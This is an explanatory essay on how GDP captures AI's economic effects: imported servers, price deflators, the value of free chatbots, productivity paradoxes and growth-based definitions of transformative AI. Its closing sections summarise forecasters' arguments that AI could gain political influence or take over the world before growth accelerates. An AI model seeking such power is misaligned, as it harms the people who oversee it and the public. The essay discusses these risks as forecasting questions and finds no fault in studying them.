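# Is GDP an adequate measure of AI's economic impact?

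## How GDP is built, and how AI enters it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Government statisticians compile it from surveys, tax records and customs data, and it is the usual measure of an economy's size and growth. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, people have also looked in GDP for evidence of artificial intelligence's effect on the economy.

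Two disputes have grown out of that habit. First, people get a lot of use out of AI without paying for it, so some economists think GDP misses much of AI's value. Second, several researchers have defined "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by the economic growth it would cause. GDP growth may not pick out the events they had in mind. Both disputes depend on how statisticians calculate GDP.

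### What goes into the number

The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. Flour here is an intermediate good, which a firm buys and uses up in making something else. The baker's oven, by contrast, lasts for years, so statisticians count its purchase as investment, which is a kind of final spending. Adding up all final spending gives the identity that GDP equals consumption, plus investment, plus government purchases, plus exports, minus imports.

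Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when prices rise even if the country makes nothing more. Real GDP removes price changes so that it tracks quantities. Statisticians calculate it by dividing spending by a price index called a deflator. If spending on haircuts goes up 5% and the price of a haircut goes up 3%, real output of haircuts has grown about 2%. This is easy for haircuts because they stay the same, but harder for products that improve. Suppose this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, and total spending on laptops is unchanged. A statistician who treats the two laptops as the same product records no growth, while one who decides that the price of computing has halved records a doubling of real output.

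Real growth for the whole economy is then an average over all goods. Under the method called chain-weighting, each good's growth in quantity counts in proportion to its current share of spending:

$$\text{growth} \approx \sum_i (\text{spending share}_i \times \text{quantity growth}_i)$$

A good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 1% adds 0.20 × 1% = 0.2% to growth. (The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, uses a refinement that averages over the old and new periods' prices, but for small changes the answer is nearly the same.) A good's weight is its share of spending, which can be very different from how much people rely on it. If a good becomes almost free, its weight shrinks towards zero however much of it people use.

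Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot subscription and gets it for $20 receives $30 of consumer surplus. GDP is designed to count only the $20.

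### Data centres, minus the imports

So far, AI has affected the national accounts most through construction and equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. All of that counts as investment. But most of the chips and servers come from abroad, and GDP measures domestic production. When a firm in Texas buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP does not change.

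Three Federal Reserve Board economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimate the size of this subtraction in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up the contributions to growth of software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then subtract net imports of computers and their parts. By their estimates, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after.

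The 0.14 figure comes from an unusually low quarter, so it doesn't represent AI's contribution to growth in general. In the first quarter of 2026, the same method gave a contribution of 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports, in an economy growing at 2.1%. By the third quarter, AI spending and imports nearly cancelled out again, using somewhat different categories, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn.

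The estimates are also rough because the national accounts have no separate category for AI. Soto and colleagues had to include all business software and a good deal of electrical infrastructure unrelated to AI, and they left out communications equipment used in data centres. These accounting estimates also do not measure what growth would have been without the boom, since some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere.

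Furman tried to answer that harder question with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy. He entered the amount by which data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of it went on imports. In the model, this extra spending raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. These are differences in the level of GDP, built up since mid-2024, so they aren't comparable with the quarterly growth figures. Furman also warns that this is only one model, and he left out any productivity gains from using AI.

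GDP correctly subtracts imported servers, because they are Taiwanese output and appear in Taiwan's accounts. The hardware boom adds little to American GDP because America makes little of the hardware. In gross world product, which is GDP summed over all countries, one country's import is another's export, so the subtraction cancels out.

### AI that firms buy, and AI that nobody buys

GDP accounts treat the use of AI differently from the building of it. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption and counts directly toward GDP, while a law firm's subscription is normally an intermediate good. If the firm spends $1 million on AI and sells $10 million of legal work to households, GDP includes only the $10 million, because that already covers the $1 million paid to the AI company.

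Even when GDP counts all the output, the cause of any change in it is very hard to see, as the Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue in *Making AI Count* (2025). They compare AI with steam. If anyone had kept tables of what industries bought from one another during the industrial revolution, the tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. To see that, someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, a drug company may keep buying legal and accounting services and selling drugs while AI changes how people do all three jobs. Much of the AI also comes inside products such as Microsoft 365, so there is no separate purchase to record.

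Coyle and Poquiz also make a stronger version of the objection, that AI could make measured output fall while people become better off. If a chatbot replaces a paid medical triage service and is just as accurate, those transactions disappear from the national accounts and patients lose nothing. But patients will spend the money they save on something else, and the staff may find other work, so total output may well recover and then rise. Coyle and Poquiz accept this and present the fall as a short-run possibility.

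Carol Corrado, an economist who measures intangible capital, thinks the existing accounts can do more than this suggests. Corrado (2025), in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, replies that if AI lowers costs in the industries that use it, total factor productivity (TFP) will capture the reduction, as it did with earlier technologies. She points to her own work with colleagues, which attributes about half the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024 to the production and use of software. That figure covers software of every kind, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence for her method than for any claim about generative AI. Corrado seems right that the gains reach the totals. But TFP growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of measured inputs, so a rise in it does not show that AI was responsible.

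Free chatbot use adds nothing to household consumption in GDP because its price is zero. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. The subscriptions counted as household consumption, but the free use did not, though the cost of serving free users appears in the company's books. Economists have proposed a companion measure, GDP-B, that would add the benefits of free goods, but the size of those benefits is disputed.

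### How much depends on the deflator

Even when AI has a price, the price means little until someone decides what the buyer is getting for it. The effect of that decision can be enormous, and Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have put numbers on it. (Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also works at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic.)

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine all of America's data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. The island's "AI GDP" is what it produces minus what it buys from the mainland. To estimate this, they calculated hours of chip time from data centres' electricity use and priced those hours at market rental rates. For 2025 they estimated roughly $110 billion of computing used to develop models, which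 they treat as investment, plus $164 billion of revenue from AI services, minus $23 billion for power and labour. The total, about $250 billion, had grown 145% in a year. It is close to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines and under 1% of US GDP. They guessed some of the inputs, assuming that computing power splits equally between developing models and running them, and that services sell at one and a half times the cost of the computing.

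For the deflator, Korinek and McKelvey tracked, month by month, the lowest price at which a customer could buy output from a model of a given standard, judged by benchmark scores. The price per token, the word fragment by which AI companies bill, fell by about 97% a year. Models have also been giving longer answers, which use more tokens, and after adjusting for that the fall was about 94%. A dollar therefore bought roughly 16 times as much AI output as it had a year before. Since spending on running models also grew about 2.4-fold, the real increase was about 39-fold. The deflator for computing used to develop models falls more slowly and is based on how quickly training methods improve. With both kinds of computing included, real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year.

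| US "AI GDP", from Korinek and McKelvey | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal ($ billion) | 42 | 102 | 251 |
| Real ($ billion at 2023 prices) | 42 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

At 2023 prices, the AI output of 2025 would have been worth $31 trillion, the last number in the table. That is about as much as everything the United States produced in 2025. Nobody would have bought that quantity of AI at 2023 prices. People use so much of it because it has become cheap, and much of what they use it for is worth little to them. The calculation is valid index-number arithmetic, but it is a poor measure of how much AI has benefited people.

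Korinek and McKelvey calculate that their figures could mean an extra 2 percentage points of US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that every gain in benchmark-adjusted AI output passes fully into final output. Most AI output is an intermediate good, so a quality improvement adds to GDP only if it carries through to what households and other final buyers get. A law firm whose AI subscription becomes 16 times better value does not produce 16 times as much legal advice with it, because the firm has a limited number of clients and its lawyers must still read what the model wrote. Nobody knows much about how AI output turns into final goods, and higher benchmark scores may make little difference to a user who only wants help with an email.

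So the headline figures do not mean that official growth is off by several percentage points. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that AI mismeasurement is large enough today to change official figures materially, and they accept earlier findings, including Chad Syverson's, that similar omissions from the internet era were too small to explain weak productivity growth. They are worried about the future. Better chips and free websites could raise output only through the people using them, which limited how much they could add. If AI comes to replace human labour across much of the economy, that limit weakens, and an error in the deflator could matter a great deal.

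Official price indices look very different from that of Korinek and McKelvey, who note that a quality-adjusted fall of 20% to 30% a year is an outlier in official statistics. American software prices have recently risen, which Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think may partly reflect the addition of AI features. Both findings can be true, because Korinek and McKelvey track the price of a fixed level of performance, while the software figures track packages to which vendors keep adding features. But if customers are paying more because the product does more, a complete quality adjustment would record some of that increase as extra output, not inflation.

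### What Coyle and Poquiz want collected

Coyle and Poquiz mostly ask statistical offices for more detail. They first ask for transaction or administrative data on which AI services firms buy. Existing surveys tend to record only whether a firm uses AI at all. Two British surveys they compare, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing it, but such figures don't distinguish a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI from one where someone occasionally uses it to draft a memo. They also want labour surveys to cover tasks as well as job titles, because a newspaper that replaces junior reporters with AI still employs "journalists" who now do a different job. For quality, they suggest building performance benchmarks and customer ratings into price indices. They put a lot of weight on time, both how long a firm takes to produce something and how many hours AI saves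 people at work and at home.

Some of this would belong in satellite accounts, which are tables kept alongside the main national accounts so that statisticians can try different definitions without changing headline GDP. Corrado reads Coyle and Poquiz's paper as a call for new satellite accounts, though they discuss them mainly for housework. Existing satellite accounts value unpaid housework at the wages it would cost to hire someone, a method that stops making sense once a robot does the work. Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account for AI itself, which would include free chatbots more or less automatically because it starts from the computing they use rather than what users pay.

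Giving AI its own label will probably not be enough to make it visible in the national accounts. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, makes AI a separate type of software. Corrado calls the new category "next to useless" for seeing AI in the accounts, because companies have already built AI into search engines and office programs. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, have run into the same problem. They say the two main obstacles to measuring AI production are deciding what to include and finding the data.

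### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said the same of AI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls also found no measurable effect on aggregate productivity. According to Lichtenberg (2026), however, one of its authors said there may be real gains that the statistics cannot detect.

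The simplest explanation is that AI hasn't done much yet. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Another explanation applies to any technology that firms have to reorganise around. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that new general-purpose technologies need a lot of supporting intangible investment, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. National accounts measure much of this investment badly or not at all. A Brookings analysis lists curated datasets, prompt libraries and internal evaluation systems among the things firms build for AI but mostly record as running costs.

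Suppose a firm can produce 100 units a year with a fixed workforce. This year it diverts effort worth 10 units to reorganising around AI and sells 90, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. Its true productivity has not changed, because it has also produced 10 units' worth of better organisation, which the statistics leave out. Next year, with the reorganisation finished, the same workforce sells 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, but the true rise is 15%, from 100 to 115. Measured growth is too low in the first year and too high in the second, and a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

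When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software, they found that TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. This gap in the level accumulated over many years of computerisation, before generative AI. Whether AI is following the same path is an open question, and Slok wrote that maybe there is a J-curve for AI and maybe not. Flat productivity is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and a disappointing technology. Telling them apart now would take direct measurements of what firms are spending to reorganise, which the accounts mostly don't contain.

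## What free AI is worth to users, and whether the omission is large

GDP also omits the value households get from free chatbots, which is separate from the uncounted investment in the J-curve. Estimating the size of this omission requires putting a monetary value on a service that has no price.

### Paying people to quit Facebook

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, and Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon estimate what a free service is worth to its users by offering them money to stop using it. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), they and Eggers gave each of about 2,900 American Facebook users one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum, which varied at random between $1 and $1,000.

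Participants in this design accept or refuse a set payment to give up Facebook, so they don't have to name a price. If 60% of the people offered $20 keep Facebook, and 45% of those offered $60 keep it, those are two points on a demand curve, and enough different offers give the rest. The curve shows willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good they already have. Since Facebook is free, all of that value is consumer surplus.

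The researchers picked one respondent in 200 and carried out that person's choice, paying only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for the month. The median WTA was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error were too wide to tell whether the true value had fallen. A 1-in-200 chance of $50 is worth 25 cents, so careless answers cost people little. Still, heavy users and people with more friends on the site required more money to give it up, as one would expect. In the conference talk *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a larger experiment, run with Facebook's owner, Meta, on about 40,000 people in 13 countries. In that experiment, one choice in 50 was carried out and the median was $31.

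Brynjolfsson and his co-authors asked purely hypothetical questions about broad categories such as search engines, because it is hard to check whether someone has gone a year without them. The median person wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up online maps.

The same paper contains a good reason to distrust those dollar amounts. In another survey, people picked the best and worst options from lists that mixed losing a service with losing pay. They ranked going without search engines for a year as worse than earning $500 less, but not as bad as earning $1,000 less. They ranked losing the whole internet as less bad than earning $5,000 less. The two methods produce broadly similar rankings of which goods people value most, but their dollar values for search engines differ at least 17-fold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that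 the ranking method comes closer to willingness to pay, which is usually lower than WTA, and much lower for things people are used to getting free. Income also limits how much people can pay, but not how much they can ask for.

### From valuations to GDP-B

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, give two ways to calculate GDP-B, a companion measure to GDP. They try both on Facebook's growth from no users in 2003 to 202 million American users in 2017.

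The simpler method adds to GDP the extra income people would need to be as well off without the free good. Pooling the 2016 and 2017 experiments gives a median of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Multiplying by 202 million users gives $102 billion, which is added to a 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. This raises real growth over the 14 years from 28.82% to 29.50%, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

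The other method uses a reservation price, the price at which nobody would want any of a good. Economists can treat a good that doesn't exist yet as if it were on sale at its reservation price, so its arrival works like a price cut. Slightly simplified, the adjustment is

$$\text{addition to growth} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times(\text{reservation price} - \text{current valuation})\times \text{users}}{\text{GDP in the starting year}}$$

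The calculation includes a factor of one half because demand builds up gradually as the price falls, so the gain is the area of a triangle rather than a rectangle. For Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a reservation price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,790 in 2017 dollars. Half the difference between $2,790 and $506, times 202 million users, is $231 billion. Dividing by 2003 GDP, which was about $15 trillion in 2017 dollars, gives 1.54%, or 0.11 percentage points a year.

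That result depends heavily on the reservation price, which nobody can observe. The $2,152 comes from fitting a straight line to the responses after dropping the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including those offers raises it to $8,126. A rule of thumb from earlier research on a new breakfast cereal gives $780. Official GDP grew by 1.83% a year over the period. GDP-B grew by 1.84% with the lowest of the three prices, 1.91% with the middle one and 2.20% with the highest.

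The paper's abstract gives a larger addition for improvements in smartphones, about 0.63 points a year. But the only smartphone calculation shown in the draft covers just the camera and comes to 0.21 points. It is based on an experiment in which researchers offered to seal the phone cameras of 213 Dutch students with tamper-proof tape for a month. Both smartphone figures are probably best treated as illustrations of the method.

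GDP-B also keeps ordinary real GDP as its base, which is why the economist Philip Trammell thinks it leaves a deeper problem untouched.

### $172 billion a year for chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum between $1 and $500. The area under the resulting demand curve gives an average WTA of $124.50. They took the number of users from a separate survey, in which 56% of adults said they used generative AI. So the total was

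$124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year.

The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the estimate, gives $183 billion for July 2026. Between March and July 2026 the average user's valuation fell slightly, and the total rose only because more people were using the tools.

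These totals are uncertain because the survey answers are hypothetical, like the ones about search engines: nobody in the AI surveys lost access to anything. The totals aren't necessarily too high, though. Brynjolfsson reports that people asked for more money to give up Facebook when the consequences were real than when they were imaginary, but nobody has yet run a chatbot study with real consequences.

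A bigger worry is that the total depends on few people. The median user in March 2026 would have quit for about $11, compared with an average of $124.50, while 12% turned down the top offer of $500. The calculation counts nobody at more than $500, so those people contribute roughly $60 (12% × $500) to the average. Nearly half of the $172 billion therefore comes from people for whom we know only that they refused $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the cap may make their total too low, which is true if these people meant what they said, but some may have refused because they disliked the question.

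The GDP-B paper used the median for Facebook so that extreme answers wouldn't drive the result. Using the median for chatbots would give about $16 billion. The average is the right figure to multiply for a total, because a programmer who really would lose thousands of dollars without AI should count for more than someone who uses it for recipes. But since the published chatbot estimate uses the average and the Facebook estimate uses the median, the two are not comparable, and they don't show that chatbots are already worth more to Americans than Facebook was in 2017.

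Some of this value is also already counted in GDP, since nearly half of the respondents use AI at work. If a consultant asks for $500 to give up AI for a month because it helps her finish reports, much of that $500 reflects output that her clients already pay for. Multiplying the monthly value by 12 to get a yearly one is also a guess. The 2026 paper suggests that people might lose more from a year without AI than from 12 separate months without it, while in hypothetical questions about Facebook, people valued a year at about 10 times a month.

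### "GDP was never meant to measure that"

Many economists would object that GDP measures production, so leaving out consumer surplus is no more a flaw than leaving out happiness. The GDP-B paper agrees that GDP is a measure of production, and argues that this is why another measure is needed. People use GDP to judge whether life is getting better, and it can mislead them when a free good replaces a paid one.

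Paul Schreyer, a director of statistics at the OECD, argues that free digital goods involve production that the accounts miss, because households combine the free service with their own time and devices to produce leisure. On this view, using Facebook is a form of household production, like unpaid cooking and childcare, which GDP also leaves out.

I think the modest reply works, but it doesn't make GDP-B a corrected version of GDP. Every ordinary good yields consumer surplus too, and GDP leaves all of it out. In the 2019 rankings, the thing people least wanted to lose for a year was their toilet, and they ranked that loss as worse than earning $20,000 less. GDP counts toilets only at their price, so a measure that also counts Facebook at its full value to users mixes two standards. Adding up the surplus on everything would be an enormous project, though Brynjolfsson's team has started with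 surveys covering hundreds of ordinary goods.

### Syverson's missing $2.7 trillion

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year over the following decade. Smartphones and social networks spread during that decade, so some economists suspected that productivity growth only seemed to slow because the statistics missed new digital output, an idea known as the mismeasurement hypothesis. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who also co-wrote the J-curve paper, calculates that without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 for every American. He then tests in four ways whether the statistics could have missed that much output.

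Syverson began with other countries. If uncounted digital goods caused the slowdown, it should be worst where people use or make the most digital technology. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he looked at, all but Spain, and the size of the slowdown was not visibly related to the share of households with broadband or to the size of the digital industries. The broadband comparison is imprecise because only 25 countries had the data. Its margin of error is wide enough to include a slowdown nearly 0.7 percentage points a year larger in a country where 70% of households have broadband than in one where 30% do.

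Syverson next collected other researchers' estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access and updated them to 2015. Most came to less than $150 billion. The largest by far used a method that values the time people spend online. Syverson raised it further by assuming that every waking hour outside work and personal care was leisure, worth the average after-tax wage. Even then, it gave $842 billion of new surplus since 2004, less than a third of $2.7 trillion.

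In his 2025 talk, Brynjolfsson reported higher numbers. Ten popular digital goods were worth $1.29 trillion a year to Americans, and very preliminary results for 24 categories came to $900 a month per person, or $10,800 a year, compared with Syverson's $8,400. But the $10,800 is for a decade later, includes things like email that people already had in 2004, and doesn't account for people using one category more if they lost another. It makes this test less decisive than it was in 2016 but doesn't reverse the result.

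Syverson also tested the hypothesis against the industries that make digital products, which made up only 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Their measured output, after inflation, grew from about $855 billion in 2004 to $1.4 trillion in 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output would have risen almost fivefold, and output per worker by 363%. This is a strong argument against the idea that price indices missed that much quality improvement, but a weaker one against the claim about free goods, because a good can be worth many times what its producer earns from it.

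The last test compares GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other earnings. The two should be equal, but statisticians compile them from different data. If companies paid engineers to build things they then gave away, the wages would show up in income with no matching sales in GDP. Income did exceed GDP after 2004, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap began in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it coincided with unusually high profits and a fall in labour's share of income.

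Syverson does not think any one of these four tests is decisive, but concludes from them together that much, and probably most, of the slowdown was real. In the published article, Syverson (2017) estimated the missing output at $3 trillion or more and reached the same conclusion.

### Feldstein, and computers made at home

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, made the best-known case on the other side in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income, and Productivity* (2017). He argued that official statistics handle quality change badly, partly because statisticians often judge an improvement by what it cost to make. A better product that costs no more to produce can then look like no improvement. Price indices also miss the gain from the arrival of new goods, because they pick up those goods only once they are on sale. The reservation price in GDP-B is meant to capture that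 gain.

Feldstein is probably right that official growth is too low, but it was also too low before 2004, and the slowdown is the difference in growth between the two periods. If uncounted benefits added half a percentage point to true growth every year, before and after 2004, official growth would be too low by that amount throughout, and the slowdown would be as large as it looked. Syverson points out in slides on the same work that mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it changed around 2004.

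David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf looked for such a change in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found that official figures understated improvements in computer hardware, but that this had a larger effect between 1995 and 2004, when America made more of its own hardware, so correcting the error made the measured slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. They accepted that Google searches and Facebook had brought consumers large benefits but, like Schreyer, said these arose in people's unpaid time, outside the market output that productivity statistics cover.

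Most of what the two sides say is compatible. Free digital goods can be worth a great deal to their users, official growth can be too low, and the slowdown after 2004 can still be mostly real. But the claim that the slowdown was largely an illusion has held up poorly.

### What the AI omission adds to growth

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. The $183 billion estimate for July 2026 is a level, and only the increase in it could add to growth. That increase was $67 billion in a year, or about 0.2% of American GDP, which Furman's figures for data-centre spending imply is about $34 trillion. For comparison, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

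An extra 0.2 percentage points of growth is a lot for one kind of product, but too little to change the overall picture of American growth. It is about twice the higher of the two main estimates for Facebook, though the AI figure uses averages and the Facebook one uses medians. The AI figure also leaves out AI's effects on firms. Korinek and McKelvey point out that AI could replace labour, which earlier digital goods did not, so the small omissions of the past are a poor guide to later ones. For free chatbots alone to add a full percentage point to growth, their value to users would have to rise by about $340 billion in a single year, five times the rise between July 2025 and July 2026.

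## Output growth as a definition of transformative AI

Researchers who define transformative AI by its effect on growth have in mind rates from about 19% to 100% a year, in a world economy that has been growing at about 3%. Missing one percentage point of growth would be a serious error in the national accounts, but it is small compared with those rates, so the uncounted value of chatbots hardly matters here. It matters much more whether the growth would arrive at the same time as the changes that worry these researchers.

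### The definitions in annual growth rates

An economy that doubles in $T$ years grows by an average of $2^{1/T} - 1$ a year, so the definitions can be put on one scale.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to define "takeoff speed" precisely, meaning how quickly AI goes from limited to overwhelming effects on the world. A fast takeoff usually means one that takes minutes or days, and a slow one takes decades or centuries, but AI Impacts points out that the criteria for deciding that a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, for example 10%, 16%, 23% and 28% in successive years. The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling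 begins because otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, since any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI in a 2020 draft report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She starts from software with at least as profound an impact as the industrial revolution, during which world growth rose from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. By analogy, AI is transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people used it everywhere it was profitable. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she started from an economy that doubles every 25 years. With a tenfold speed-up, it would double every two and a half years, which means growing by about 32% a year.

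In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), her colleague Tom Davidson asked whether gross world product (GWP) could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI more loosely, without a growth rate. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, he uses the term for AI that brings a "qualitatively different future", and he concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

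| Definition | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow takeoff | 19% on average over four years, before any year of 100% | 4 years, before 1 year |
| Cotra's transformative AI | about 20–30%, if people used it wherever profitable | about 2.5–4 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | over 30% | under 2.6 years |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | none given | none given |

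### Why they chose growth, and what "if used" does

Output growth is easier to agree on than whether a technology is as important as the steam engine, because output is a public number that people outside the AI industry compile and economists already forecast. Davidson used this definition to examine Cotra's estimate of about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which seemed high for such an extraordinary claim. He reasoned that if economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, that would rule out transformative AI too. He found no such reasons, but the definition let him use economic history as evidence about AI.

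That check works only because he restated Cotra's definition as AI that *drives* growth of 20–30%, leaving out her assumption about use. Suppose a system could run most of the world's laboratories and offices, but every government restricts it to answering email, and world growth stays at 3%. The system would be transformative under her definition but not under his. To show that it isn't transformative in her sense, a critic would need evidence that growth would have stayed low even if people had used it widely, and GDP reflects only actual use. Growth of 3% therefore cannot show that her threshold hasn't been met, although growth of 30% traceable to AI would come close to confirming that it has.

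The clause is reasonable if the aim is to describe the technology rather than the politics around it. But it gives up much of growth's appeal as a measure, because nobody publishes statistics on what would have happened. The meaning of "profitable" is also unclear. If a hospital needed five years of approvals to use an AI doctor, the approvals could count either as a barrier to a profitable use or as a cost that makes the use unprofitable.

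### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that growth is a poor marker for the date he thinks matters, the "point of no return" when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That date could come well before any visible disaster.

His first premise is that faster growth would be a delayed effect of certain AI capabilities. Firms would have to design products, test them and build factories, and the J-curve gives another reason for delay. The second premise is that the point of no return would also be a delayed effect of AI capabilities, perhaps different ones. Third, nothing ties the two sets of capabilities together, or the two delays. If $c$ is the date when the relevant capabilities arrive and $d$ is the delay before they take effect, then

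$$\text{gap between the two dates} = (c_{\text{growth}} - c_{\text{no return}}) + (d_{\text{growth}} - d_{\text{no return}})$$

Suppose the capabilities that could speed up growth arrive in 2030 and take six years to spread through the economy. Dangerous capabilities arrive in 2032 but take effect within a year. The point of no return then comes in 2033, three years before growth picks up in 2036. Growth is a good marker of that point only if the two kinds of capability arrive at about the same time and take about as long to have their effects, or if the differences happen to cancel out.

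Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think the point of no return might come before rapid economic growth. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, while a single very expensive system might be enough to gain political influence. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market. He accepts that growth might come first, and his argument depends only on the order being uncertain.

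One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate somewhat beforehand. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and AI that can do that many may already be able to do the dangerous tasks. This is plausible, but the 30% is a guess. A rise in growth from 3% to 5% would require much less automation and still give some warning. He is more sympathetic to using the stock-market value of AI companies, since investors can react before output does.

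### Did European conquest come before growth?

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching world output for signs of a new era would have noticed it only long after Europeans had conquered the Aztecs.

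Commenters on the post disputed the second half of this claim. By one estimate, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. World population growth also rose, from about 0.09% a year to 0.18%. Population is a rough proxy for output in economies where most people farmed. On these figures, the acceleration was well under way by 1700, and an observer would have seen it by looking at the leading countries rather than the whole world.

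He agreed that output in the most technologically advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth would presumably speed up there first. He also said that the industrial revolution supported his view less than he had thought. But the same estimates partly support him, because Spain, which conquered more of the Americas than any other country, saw its population growth rise only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year. An observer would have had to watch the right country to see growth accelerate, and in 1520 could naturally have chosen Spain. The precedent shows that conquest can come before a clear acceleration in the conqueror's own economy, but it is much weaker evidence that the leading economies would show no sign of it at all.

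### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano expects growth to come first because of how people invest. He argues that before anyone can build incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build slightly worse AI that is still enormously profitable. If a project could raise a large sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, a rival could have spent half as much six months earlier on a less capable system that still transformed the world, and collected the profits. The most dangerous systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal, so his "slow" takeoff involves more disruption before powerful AI than a fast one would.

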